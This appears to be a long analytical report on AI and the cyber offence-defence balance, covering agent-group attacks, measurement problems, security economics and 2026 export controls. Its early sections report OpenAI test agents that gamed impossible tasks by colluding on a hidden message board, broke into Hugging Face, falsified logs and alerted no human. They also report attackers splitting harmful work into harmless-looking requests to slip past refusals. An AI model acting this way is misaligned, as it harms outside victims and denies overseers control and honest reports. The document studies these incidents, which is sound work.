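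Pooling probably worked better against Hugging Face because agents could test one another's discoveries. An agent can test a stolen password by trying it, but it has to weigh a fact about a job applicant against other facts. If that is the reason, groups of agents will tend to have a larger advantage in hacking than in work that depends on judgement, including much of defence.

### Teams and single agents at equal cost

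A group of agents also costs more to run than one agent, so a fair comparison has to hold spending constant. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The group, running Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 using 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Agents working separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

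The team found about 10 vulnerabilities per million tokens, and the separate agents found about 3. But roughly half of the team's finds were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both covered, the team found about 5 per million, which Anthropic considers comparable to the separate agents' rate. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, so a defender would gain from using both.

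This suggests that coordination adds little to a search that divides neatly into parts, but it may add more to an attack. Anderson points out that many agents working at once can do more before a defender responds, and that one agent may use another's findings to decide where to look. The attack on Hugging Face fits this explanation because each step depended on an earlier discovery. However, nobody has compared it with a single agent given the same total budget.

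Coordination gets harder when agents depend on one another's work. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that made it into the game fell steeply as teams grew, and agents often abandoned conflicting changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by keeping mainly to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still combined most of their work. A defender should therefore not assume that an attacker with eight times as many agents can do eight times as much.

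Anderson cites a finding by Shen and colleagues that organisations of AI agents often acted more unethically than a single agent running the same model. One possible reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for another to handle.

### Whether safety carries over from members to groups

Anderson argues that many safety properties do not carry over from individual agents to groups. For example, a group may not be easy to monitor even if each of its members is, or it may have a dangerous ability that none of them has. Tests and monitors designed for one agent at a time could therefore miss the danger.

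The GTG-1002 campaign is good evidence for this claim. The hackers divided the harm into requests that looked harmless, so refusing harmful requests did not protect anyone. Recognising the harm required knowing how the tasks fitted together, and no single agent needed to know that.

The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence, because the members were not clearly safe to begin with. Anderson acknowledges that agents usually found the message board while they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that the models had never solved 22% of ExploitGym's tasks (198 of 898), but that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join, so the board attracted the agents that were most stuck and most persistent.

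Being in a group still seems to have made the agents behave worse. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. One reasoned that the attack was outside its task but concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. They found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Some reported security problems to the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

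Participation may also have been so high because copies of one model in the same situation can reach the same decision without influencing one another, as Anthropic's agents did when they flooded the job system. Anderson allows that bad ideas may spread from agent to agent or arise separately from something in a shared environment. These two causes call for different remedies, just as cascades and correlated failures do. To tell which caused the high participation, OpenAI would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a message board.

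Better safeguards on each agent may still prevent many such groups from forming. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often its models broke into infrastructure outside their task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software used in its products. This does not refute Anderson, since a group might form anyway and be less safe than its members. But it suggests that how the individual agents were set up explains a good part of what happened in July.

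### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

Anderson argues, more speculatively, that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from. He gives three reasons. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help, and so to seek out others. If agents in a group sometimes acquire new goals, ambitious new goals give those agents more reason to recruit. And when developers try to shut groups down, the most persistent groups survive.

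He calls the evidence from Hugging Face mixed, which is fair. The agents did look for help when they got stuck, as he would predict, but they were stuck because their tasks were impossible. Their goal was a passing score, and it was still their goal five days later. PHASEONE[big] appears to have stopped focusing on Hugging Face once the intrusion seemed unlikely to help achieve that goal.

The agents' methods became far more ambitious than their goal. A request for advice about one software flaw led to a break-in at another company, and 66 of the 100 agents in the sample showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. This makes risk harder for defenders to estimate, because a firm usually bases its estimate on what its data would be worth to a thief or a spy. Hugging Face became a target because agents thought it might help them pass a test, and they would probably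 have ignored it if their tasks had been solvable.

The evidence on persistence is hard to interpret. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the software server, which erased an earlier message board, and by 8 July agents had created new boards. This could be selection of the kind Anderson describes. But OpenAI found that its models had learned to use improvised channels during training, where cooperation sometimes earned them a reward. The new agents may have repeated a learned habit, with no group surviving from one board to the next.

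The other incidents add little evidence, because people chose the goals of the GTG-1002 campaign and AISI's agents were trying to complete a hacking challenge. Anderson's reasons are plausible, but no incident so far shows a group of agents moving on to a larger goal.

### Attribution when nobody meant the outcome

Asking who would gain from an attack, where investigators often start, was little use to Hugging Face because its attackers wanted answers to a test. The company announced the attack on 16 July and could at first blame only unknown autonomous agents, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that it had also contacted the FBI.

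OpenAI did not know who the attacker was either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about different activity led its staff to stop the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's server name in its investigation. The two companies had to compare evidence to identify the attacker, because neither had enough alone.

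If 700 people had conspired, one of them would probably have talked or confessed much sooner. Here the AI agents told no one, and the people responsible for them could not confess because they did not know about the conspiracy.

Wijk and colleagues could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it because OpenAI had kept records and shared them. They could do this even though about 7% of the agents had falsified small parts of their own logs in experiments, and fewer than 1% of messages carried a digital signature to prove who had sent them. An investigator without OpenAI's help would have had almost none of this evidence. Investigators would also have almost none if criminals ran open-weight models on rented computers and deleted the logs.

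The agents in this case also wrote to one another in more or less readable English. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents could hide coordination in messages that look harmless even to an observer who sees all of them. The investigator might then be unable to tell a conspiracy from many similar agents making similar choices.

Even with complete records, it may be unclear whose action caused the harm. Suppose an attack needs five discoveries, each of which three agents would have made within the hour. Removing any single agent would not have prevented the attack, so no agent is responsible under the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without it. Stopping the agents from communicating would have prevented the attack. The test gives a sensible answer only when applied to the group or to whoever made the group possible.

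That points to OpenAI, although it did not intend the attack. It set tasks that nobody could complete, gave the agents a shared server, and had rewarded some of the habits they relied on. On 27 June its security staff had traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has since said that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. However a court might judge this, the threat of retaliation would not have deterred a company that did not know it was attacking anyone, but rules requiring it to look more closely might have prevented the attack.

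Counting the whole group as OpenAI's also identifies who could have stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents shut down at once, including all 11 that the analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs. Activity on the message board fell sharply before Hugging Face had locked any agents out.

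## Measuring the balance for a whole society

The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into a company that nobody told them to attack, but one incident can't show whether society as a whole has become easier to attack. Finding out would take data on many attackers and defenders over several years. Researchers would also have to decide what to count, because writers on cyber conflict have used "the balance" to mean several different things.

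### Different meanings, different answers

Lohn's 2025 survey of the cyber debate covers several of these meanings. Some writers ask how often rivals will attack, which was Jervis's original concern. Others compare what the two sides spend, or add up the damage. Still others ask how much influence a country gains from being able to attack, since a small state can threaten the many computers of a more advanced one. Lohn also considers inconvenience, such as an employee having to remember thirty passwords because attackers have the advantage, even if nobody ever breaks in.

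These measures can disagree. In the following invented example, AI makes attacks more common but less successful, and defenders spend more:

| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that succeed | 10% | 3% |
| Average loss per success | $1 million | $400,000 |
| Total losses | $100 million | $60 million |
| Spending on defence | $50 million | $120 million |
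| Losses plus defence | $150 million | $180 million |

The offence appears to have gained enormously if we count attacks, but to have lost ground if we count damage. The best single measure for a whole society seems to be losses plus defence spending, because money spent on defence is also a cost of having attackers. By that measure, society is $30 million a month worse off. Some of the extra defence spending may be waste, though, if firms are mainly competing not to be the weakest target.

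Lohn doubts that a single definition of the balance is feasible or even desirable, and thinks it is more useful to ask which way AI shifts it. The survey describes 44 likely effects of AI on cyber conflict, which are too mixed to support a single overall conclusion.

A shift in the balance is easier to measure than the balance itself. A count that always misses four out of five attacks understates the number of attacks, but it still rises by 20% when attacks do. But analysts still have to work out whether AI caused the shift. Attacks may also increase because of a war or because firms have moved more business online, so analysts need to compare any rise with the trend before capable AI arrived.

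It helps to measure the causes of the balance as well as its effects. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) examine how the release of an AI system affects society as a whole, instead of making the usual comparison of two opponents. Most of their six factors are hard to quantify, but the cost of access is an exception. They grade it only as low, medium or high, whereas researchers could express it in dollars by working out what a successful break-in costs with a model that anyone can use, and what a small firm pays to find and fix a flaw with the same model.

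Suppose the cost of a break-in falls from $2,000 to $200 and the cost of a repair falls from $500 to $100. Defence has become cheaper, but the ratio of attack cost to defence cost has halved, from 4 to 2. A change in this ratio would give early warning of a shift in the balance, but it would not be evidence of harm, since attackers don't carry out every attack they can afford.

### How the indicators mislead

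The number of attacks is the most obvious indicator, but changes in reporting distort it badly. Suppose a country suffers 10,000 attacks in one year and 12,000 in the next. If victims report 20% of attacks in both years, the official count rises from 2,000 to 2,400, matching the true increase of 20%. If a new law raises reporting to 30% in the second year, the count rises to 3,600 instead, an increase of 80%.

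Even counts of the same events can differ. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed over 200 incidents affecting British infrastructure in the 12 months to May 2026, about 75% of them linked to hostile states. That is about 13 state-linked incidents a month. The headline of Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) implies 40 a month. An analyst who took one year's figure from Telecompaper and the next year's from Computer Weekly would find that attacks had tripled, even though they may not have.

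Many official data series count software flaws rather than attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and each appears once, however many victims are attacked through it. In February 2026, a flaw that an AI research agent had found in BeyondTrust's software became public. One cluster of attackers was exploiting it within four days, and five more had joined within a week (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The catalogue lists all of these attacks as a single entry. Counts for recent months are also incomplete because investigators keep discovering past incidents. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned of this in its own figures for 2025.

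Losses come closer to what matters, but they are harder to add up. The amount attackers take is a poor guide to the amount victims lose, as WannaCry showed, and stolen state secrets may have no price. Rare disasters also make average losses hard to estimate. Suppose ordinary attacks cost a country $1 billion a year, and a disaster costing another $20 billion strikes once every 20 years on average. The true average is $2 billion a year, but a ten-year record has a 60% chance of containing no disaster and showing an average of only $1 billion.

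The speed of attacks is informative only if analysts also measure the speed of defence. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, warned in November that AI is shortening the time exploitation takes, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a new flaw and defenders 60 days to repair it, and AI cuts these times to 4 days and 20. Systems would then be exposed for 16 days instead of 30, even though attackers sped up more in proportion than defenders.

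Recent figures can also exaggerate attackers' speed because they leave out slower attacks that haven't happened yet. If a flaw became public a month ago, the average can include it only if attackers used it within that month. The average time to exploitation will therefore look shorter for this year's flaws than for last year's, even if attackers are no faster. For defenders, the date a maker publishes a patch is much easier to record than the dates users install it.

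A shift in the balance may appear first in how losses are spread. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect attackers with cheap agents to turn to obscure and poorly maintained systems, and Murphy and Stone expect much the same. If that is right, break-ins should rise at small organisations before they rise at large banks, but small organisations are probably the least likely to notice or report them.

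Averages hide this kind of change. EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026) reports that EU member states averaged 71.53 out of 100 on ENISA's index of cybersecurity maturity, capabilities and resources. Two countries that scored 90 and 53 would have the same average as two that both scored 71.5, but an attacker looking for weak targets would prefer the first pair. Another limitation is that the index measures preparation, which may not reduce harm.

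National totals have one advantage over figures for individual firms, because they include the losses that displacement moves from one firm to another. But they can't show how much of any change came from displacement, which a government would need to know to decide whom to help.

### What the figures for 2026 show

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform attack and defence in cyberspace within months. Martin reported that by 22 September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. In early November experts had still seen no matching rise in exploitation. Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), nevertheless warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming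 months.

More detailed figures come from Google and from Talos, the threat intelligence unit of the network company Cisco. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, summarises the Talos research. The main monthly figures are:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New flaws published | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) | +113% | Greig |
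| Flaws exploited, average | 10.5 (2025) | 18 (January to August 2026) | +71% | Woollacott |
| Zero days exploited, average | 8 (2025) | 11 (January to August 2026) | +38% | Woollacott |
| Flaws in Microsoft's monthly release | about 100 (before June 2026) | 1,415 (October 2026) | 14 times as many | Hinton |

AI probably explains much of the jump in published flaws. According to CISA, annual submissions to the main US vulnerability database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were a third higher than a year earlier, only slightly above that trend. The doubling came later in the year, and Talos attributes it to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which arrived in April. In September, experts projected 96,000 new flaws for the whole of 2026, but the count had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

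More published flaws do not necessarily mean worse software or more danger. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points out that the organisations that register flaws have been clearing backlogs, and that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained scrutiny. Registering an old flaw that has been fixed adds to the count, but everyone who installs the patch is safer.

Exploited flaws rose less, by about 70% in Google's monthly averages rather than the "almost 100%" in Woollacott's subheading. At the 2025 rate, eight months would have produced about 85 exploited flaws. Google counted 141, far more than chance would explain. Talos found a smaller rise of 37% in additions to CISA's catalogue, while published flaws rose 105%. The catalogue lags behind attacks because CISA adds a flaw only once it has evidence of exploitation.

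Most of Google's increase came from flaws that already had patches. Subtracting zero days from all exploited flaws leaves about 2.5 a month in 2025 and 7 a month in 2026. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions of a program, which would be easier than finding a new flaw. If they are right, AI has helped attackers most against defenders who patch slowly.

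These figures are consistent with the reports of no comparable rise in attacks, since those reports don't rule out a smaller rise. The figures also count flaws, and attackers can use flaws they already have against thousands more victims without raising the count. According to another Talos analysis that Hinton cites, more than a third of the flaws under active exploitation dated from 2025 or earlier. None of these series shows how much money victims lost, how quickly users installed patches or which kinds of organisation suffered most.

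Later in November, the NCSC did report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Total attacks may not have risen as much. If a country suffers 1,000 attacks a month and the share that use AI grows from 5% to 30%, AI-assisted attacks increase sixfold while the total stays the same.

Talos expects the surge in published flaws to level off. Its researchers compare the surge to the history of format string flaws, which became known in 2000. Discoveries of those flaws climbed until 2005 and then declined. The researchers argue that AI will similarly work through the backlog of old code, and that developers can use it to check new code before release. So far AI has found known types of flaw more efficiently but has not found a new type. The comparison may be too hopeful, because format string flaws were one narrow class and today's tools keep improving. After Firefox's developers fixed the flaws that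 one model found, a newer model found many more.

### Proofs, false reports and maintainers' time

AI can also rule out whole classes of flaw. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). By comparison, people needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of one operating system. For test programs built from one of these libraries, the proofs show that no input up to a set size can cause a crash from a memory error.

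A proof of this kind is better evidence than a search that finds nothing, because a stronger model can't later find a flaw that the proof rules out, though the proof covers only the stated property. The number of proved libraries measures what defenders can do, but how much safer society has become depends on how many people use the proved versions and whether attackers would have exploited the flaws that the proofs rule out.

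Meanwhile, AI has made more work for the people who maintain open-source software. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) gives the example of cURL, a networking tool that billions of devices use. Historically, about 15% of the security reports sent to the project were valid. In 2025 the share fell to 5% as AI-generated reports flooded in, and in early 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

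Maintainers read about seven reports for every real flaw when 15% of reports are valid, and 20 when only 5% are. If each report takes two hours to check, the time needed to find one real flaw rises from about 13 hours to 40, not including the time to fix it.

The reports have since improved, but handling them still takes a lot of time. cURL's founder, Daniel Stenberg, described spending several hours a day on good reports. Firefox's developers made 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. A large organisation may manage such an increase, but a volunteer who has to fix twenty times as many flaws will probably have to leave some unfixed or give up other work. No count of attacks or losses includes the time defenders spend on this work, although it is one of the clearest burdens AI has placed on them so far.

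Malicious contributions are more dangerous than false reports. Happe and colleagues cite research on attackers who hide new flaws in patches they offer to a project. The attack cost about a thousandth of what the defence did, and automated checks caught around 62% of the attempts. If each patch's chance of being caught is independent of the others, an attacker who submits five has a 91% chance of getting at least one past the checks. People therefore still have to read the patches, and every false report leaves them less time for this.

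### Tests of capability and harm in the world

On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The title refers to capability, which increases before harm does, and sometimes harm does not increase at all. An attack causes harm only if someone wants to carry it out, has access to a good enough model, and finds a victim whose defences fail. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google reported in May the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, but the criminals' own errors probably hampered it.

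Tests can overstate or understate a model's abilities. A model that breaks into a simulated network may fail against a real one where staff are watching. Conversely, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers may miss dangerous abilities before release.

The lack of a large rise in attacks is therefore not evidence that the tests were wrong, because criminals may need months to adopt a new tool, and the open-weight models that some of them rely on trail the best closed ones. The test results are most useful as forecasts that can be checked against later figures, and should not themselves be counted as harm. The NCSC has made a forecast specific enough to check, judging it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure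 by 2028.

### Why biological threats are harder to measure

The public evidence about AI and biological weapons comes mostly from tests, whereas Bengio and colleagues describe growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in real cyberattacks. They also report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those test results were a good reason for caution, but they are much weaker evidence of danger than observed misuse would be.

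An attacker also needs more than a model. Happe and colleagues note that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits abuse, whereas running another hacking agent costs very little. Suppose a cyberattack costs $10,000, of which $9,500 is skilled labour, and a biological attack costs $1 million, of which $200,000 is expertise. If AI cuts these labour and expertise costs by 90%, the cyberattack becomes 85.5% cheaper and the biological attack only 18% cheaper.

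But the cost of an attempt may matter less than its chance of success. If AI also raised a novice's chance of making a working weapon from 0.1% to 1%, the expected cost per success would fall from $1 billion to $82 million. Whether AI does anything like this depends on how much of the work a person can learn from written advice rather than through laboratory practice. Researchers can't settle that just by asking a model questions. They would need to compare novices doing harmless laboratory tasks with and without AI.

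Defences are also hard to compare. A software maker can copy a patch to millions of computers within hours, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, then given to people one at a time. The time from discovery to repair could be a useful indicator for both, but for a new disease it can only be guessed until an outbreak occurs.

The biggest difference is the number of events. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, three years without one can rule out only rates above about one a year, with 95% confidence. Thirty years without an attack would rule out only rates above about one every ten years. By contrast, Google's 141 exploited flaws in eight months are enough to detect a rise of well under 50%.

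A rare biological attack could still account for most of the expected harm. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, but about 99 decades out of 100 will pass with no deaths from such an attack.

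## Rules, norms and collective resilience

Governments have to choose policies before anyone can measure the balance well. Deterrence reduces the number of attacks by making people less willing to try, prevention reduces the share that succeed, and resilience mainly limits the damage from those that do. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) counts anticipating disruption as part of resilience, alongside the ability to keep working, recover and learn. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) applies a similar idea to whole societies, which become more resilient as they get better at a cycle of adapting to AI.

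Suppose a country suffers 100 attempted attacks a month and 10% succeed. Each successful attack costs the victim $200,000 in repairs and $100,000 for each of the eight days it cannot work, a total of $1 million. The expected loss is therefore $10 million a month. If victims recovered in three days instead of eight, the loss would fall to $5 million, the same as if the number of attacks had halved.

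Victims can restore a backup without identifying the attacker, so resilience is particularly useful against many attackers who are hard to trace. It can also deter some of them, since a victim with good backups has less reason to pay a ransom. It does little about stolen secrets, and it can't undo deaths caused by the failure of a hospital's systems.

Some evidence suggests that faster response saves money. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an IBM survey in which organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation for security contained breaches faster and saved over $2 million per breach on average. Those organisations are probably better run in other ways too, so the survey can't show how much of the saving came from AI.

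One firm's resilience can also make another firm less safe. Suppose two firms share a network and face the same figures as the two airlines described earlier. An unprotected firm has a 10% chance of a direct breach and a 20% chance of infecting the other, a breach costs 1,000, and protection costs 95. Each firm will buy protection if it expects the other to. Suppose one firm then installs backups that cut its own loss from a breach to 200. Protection is now worth only 20 to that firm, so it stops buying it. This exposes the other firm to infection, which cuts the value of that firm's protection to 80, so it stops too. The other firm's expected cost rises from 95 to 280, and the two firms' combined cost rises from 190 to 336, even before the price of the backups. Rules that make firms consider one another's safety are therefore still needed when firms become more resilient.

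### Making firms pay for the risk they pass on

Economists' standard remedy for an externality is a tax equal to the harm done to others. In the example, an unprotected firm imposes an expected loss of 200 on a protected neighbour. If protection costs 150, each firm saves 50 by going without, although both would be better off if both bought it. A tax of 200 on unprotected firms raises a firm's expected cost of going without to 300, including its own expected loss of 100. Protection is also worth 300 to the two firms together, so each firm buys it exactly when the pair benefits.

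The government needs to know how much harm an unprotected firm does, but not what protection costs. A subsidy of 200 for each protected firm would create the same incentive but would cost the treasury 400. In a 2002 policy brief with Peter Orszag, Kunreuther and Heal doubted that the US Congress would adopt such a tax, and noted that a subsidy would widen the budget deficit.

*Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) extends this approach to networks too large for anyone to track every link. Under a mild technical condition, if each member's costs include the harm it does to others, self-interested choices lead to the lowest total cost for the network. La does not claim that the model's quantities would hold in practice. A real government would have trouble estimating the right tax and could get its direction wrong. Where protection mainly diverts attackers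 to other firms, a tax on unprotected firms would encourage security spending that is already too high.

A minimum standard is cruder but requires less information. It makes most sense where one badly protected firm exposes all the others. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required screening of all checked bags for bombs by the end of 2002, so an airline's decision to screen bags no longer depended on what it expected other airlines to do. Standards work less well when inspectors cannot easily see whether a firm complies. They can check that a company has a patching policy, but may miss the one old application its staff forgot, as happened at Equifax.

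Liability makes a firm pay afterwards for the harm it passes on, but only if someone can trace the harm to the firm. If courts can trace only one infection in five to its source, the firm's expected payment falls from 200 to 40, less than the 50 it saves by going unprotected. Courts could award five times the damage to make up for this, but a small firm might go bankrupt before it paid. Kunreuther and Heal point out that after the Pan Am bombing, investigators needed considerable forensic work to identify the transferred bag that had held the bomb. AI agents that leave little evidence of who runs them will often make tracing harder.

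Insurers can offer lower premiums to firms that protect themselves. But an insurer that covers only one of the two firms saves 100 when that firm buys protection, and has no reason to reward it for the 200 this saves the other firm. An insurer that covered both would save 300. Research by Annette Hofmann, summarised by La, similarly found that a monopoly insurer can produce a better result than competing insurers. But a single flaw could then lead all of that insurer's customers to claim at once. Other work La reviews suggests that such correlated losses may cause the insurance market to fail, and insured firms may also take less care.

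Kunreuther and Heal prefer to combine a standard with insurance and private inspections. Insurers would hire the inspectors and have reason to want strict inspections, because they pay for any accident. Government inspectors could then concentrate on the remaining firms. If government inspectors can visit 50 of 1,000 firms a year, each firm has a 5% chance of a visit. If 800 firms choose private inspection, the chance for each of the other 200 rises to 25%. Kunreuther and Heal described trials at chemical plants in Delaware and Pennsylvania as encouraging but gave no figures, so the trials are weak evidence for using the method on computer networks.

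### The smallest group that leads the rest

A government may not have to persuade every firm to invest. Heal and Kunreuther (2002) showed in *You Only Die Once* that a few firms, or even one, can sometimes lead all the others to invest. They call the smallest group that can do this the minimum critical coalition.

In their example, three airlines transfer bags to one another, and a bomb causes a loss of 1,000. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 10% chance of a bomb in their own bags and a 10% chance of passing one on. Airline 3 has a 50% chance of passing one on. A transferred bomb is equally likely to go to either of the other airlines. Screening costs airline 1 and airline 2 85 each. Its value to airline 1 depends on who else screens:

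| Who else screens | Expected loss from transferred bags | Value of screening to airline 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 287.5 | 71.25 |
| Airline 2 | 250 | 75 |
| Airline 3 | 50 | 95 |
| Both | 0 | 100 |

If nobody else screens, airline 1 will not pay 85 for something worth 71.25. A decision by airline 2 to screen barely changes this, but once airline 3 screens, the value rises to 95 and airline 1 follows. Airline 2 is in the same position, so it follows too. (The paper gives 90 instead of 95, which does not follow from its own formula for three airlines, but the conclusion is the same.)

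Heal and Kunreuther do not specify airline 3's own risk and costs. Suppose it also has a 10% chance of a bomb in its own bags, and pays 120 to screen. Screening is worth about 90 to it when nobody else screens, so a subsidy of 30 would persuade it, and the other two would then screen without a subsidy. If each airline expected the others not to screen, persuading all three would take about 57 in subsidies. Either way, total expected costs would fall from about 905 to 290.

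Heal and Kunreuther proved that if such a coalition exists and is smaller than the whole group, it consists of the members that impose the most risk on others. These are not necessarily the largest firms or the ones that would lose the most. In a computer network, they might include a cloud provider or the maker of a widely used program. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, add that the smallest coalition is also the cheapest way to move everyone from the bad equilibrium to the good one.

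The saving is much smaller when all the members are alike. If ten identical computers share one network, with the same 10% and 20% risks as before and protection costing 50, six owners have to buy protection before the other four will. The method also works only when one member's protection makes protection more valuable to others, so it would not work for vaccination. The theorem can be used to identify which firms to look for, but not to estimate how often real networks contain a small group with this much influence.

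### Firms that stay out

A security scheme can benefit all its members and still fail to attract enough volunteers. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, proved that no system of taxes and rewards can guarantee the best level of investment, voluntary participation and a balanced budget in every case. This is because a firm that stays out still benefits when the others improve their security.

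One of their proofs uses a network with one central member linked to all the others. Suppose it has ten firms that each stand to lose $1 million, and only the central firm supplies effort, at $100,000 a unit. As in the earlier best-shot example, the central firm stops at 2.3 units, which leaves a 10% risk. The group would do best with 4.6 units, which would cut the risk to 1% and save the ten firms a total of $670,000 after the cost of the extra effort.

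The extra effort would cost the central firm another $230,000 and reduce its own expected loss by $90,000, so it needs a payment of $140,000. The other nine firms would gain $90,000 each and could easily afford this between them. But if one refuses to pay, the central firm will still do nearly as much for the remaining members, and the risk to the firm that refused rises only from 1% to 1.1%. Refusing costs that firm about $1,100, so it will not pay more than that to take part. The nine would therefore contribute only about $10,000 in total, about $130,000 less than the central firm needs.

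A government could fill the gap from general taxation or make the payments compulsory. Members could also exclude those that don't pay. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the International Air Transport Association could forbid its members to accept transferred bags from airlines that break its security rules. Similarly, a cloud provider could disconnect customers who leave serious flaws unpatched. Exclusion works only if members can afford to lose the outsiders' business.

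### Early access for defenders and the directive of June 2026

These remedies don't help a defender whose tools are much weaker than the attacker's. Developers and governments can reduce that inequality by giving defenders strong models first and restricting access for others, but it is hard to decide how many defenders to include. If each organisation with early access has a 0.5% chance per month of losing control of the model, the chance of at least one leak in three months is 14% with ten organisations and 53% with fifty. But a programme with only ten members leaves most systems without help.

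The United States abruptly restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June that required a licence before any foreign person could use them. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

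The letter cited a risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

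On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, 18 days after it began (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*).

Lawyers questioned whether export law allowed any of this. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies that remote use of software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that one of the rules cited applies to military intelligence users from specified countries, whereas the order covered all foreign nationals. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts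 were unclear.

The strongest argument for restriction is that a model able to find unknown flaws and write working exploits is most dangerous before anyone has patched those flaws. A government that waits for proof of misuse may act too late. The partial release of 26 June fits this reasoning fairly well, because the first organisations to regain access were those whose failure would harm many others. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* describes the directive as a disputed safety measure that used the wrong legal instrument, rather than a deliberate attempt to cut off Europe.

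The best case for openness is that defenders need models as good as their attackers', and that attackers will get such models anyway. A coalition that included Microsoft, NVIDIA and Mozilla argued in July that relying on a few closed models also creates single points of failure. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. The think tank CEPA thought the order had hurt cyber defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground.

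If open models can already do what the government wants to restrict, a restriction mostly hampers defenders who obey it. If they can't, a delay of a few months gives defenders with access time to make repairs. One order was a poor test of this idea because it also took the models away from American defenders for two weeks. There seems to be no estimate of how many attacks the order prevented or how many repairs it delayed.

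### States without models of their own

Woodward and Rogoyski examine what the episode means for countries that have no leading AI developer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Access to the most capable models is becoming part of national cyber defence.
2. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such models, and the directive showed that a government can withdraw access within days.
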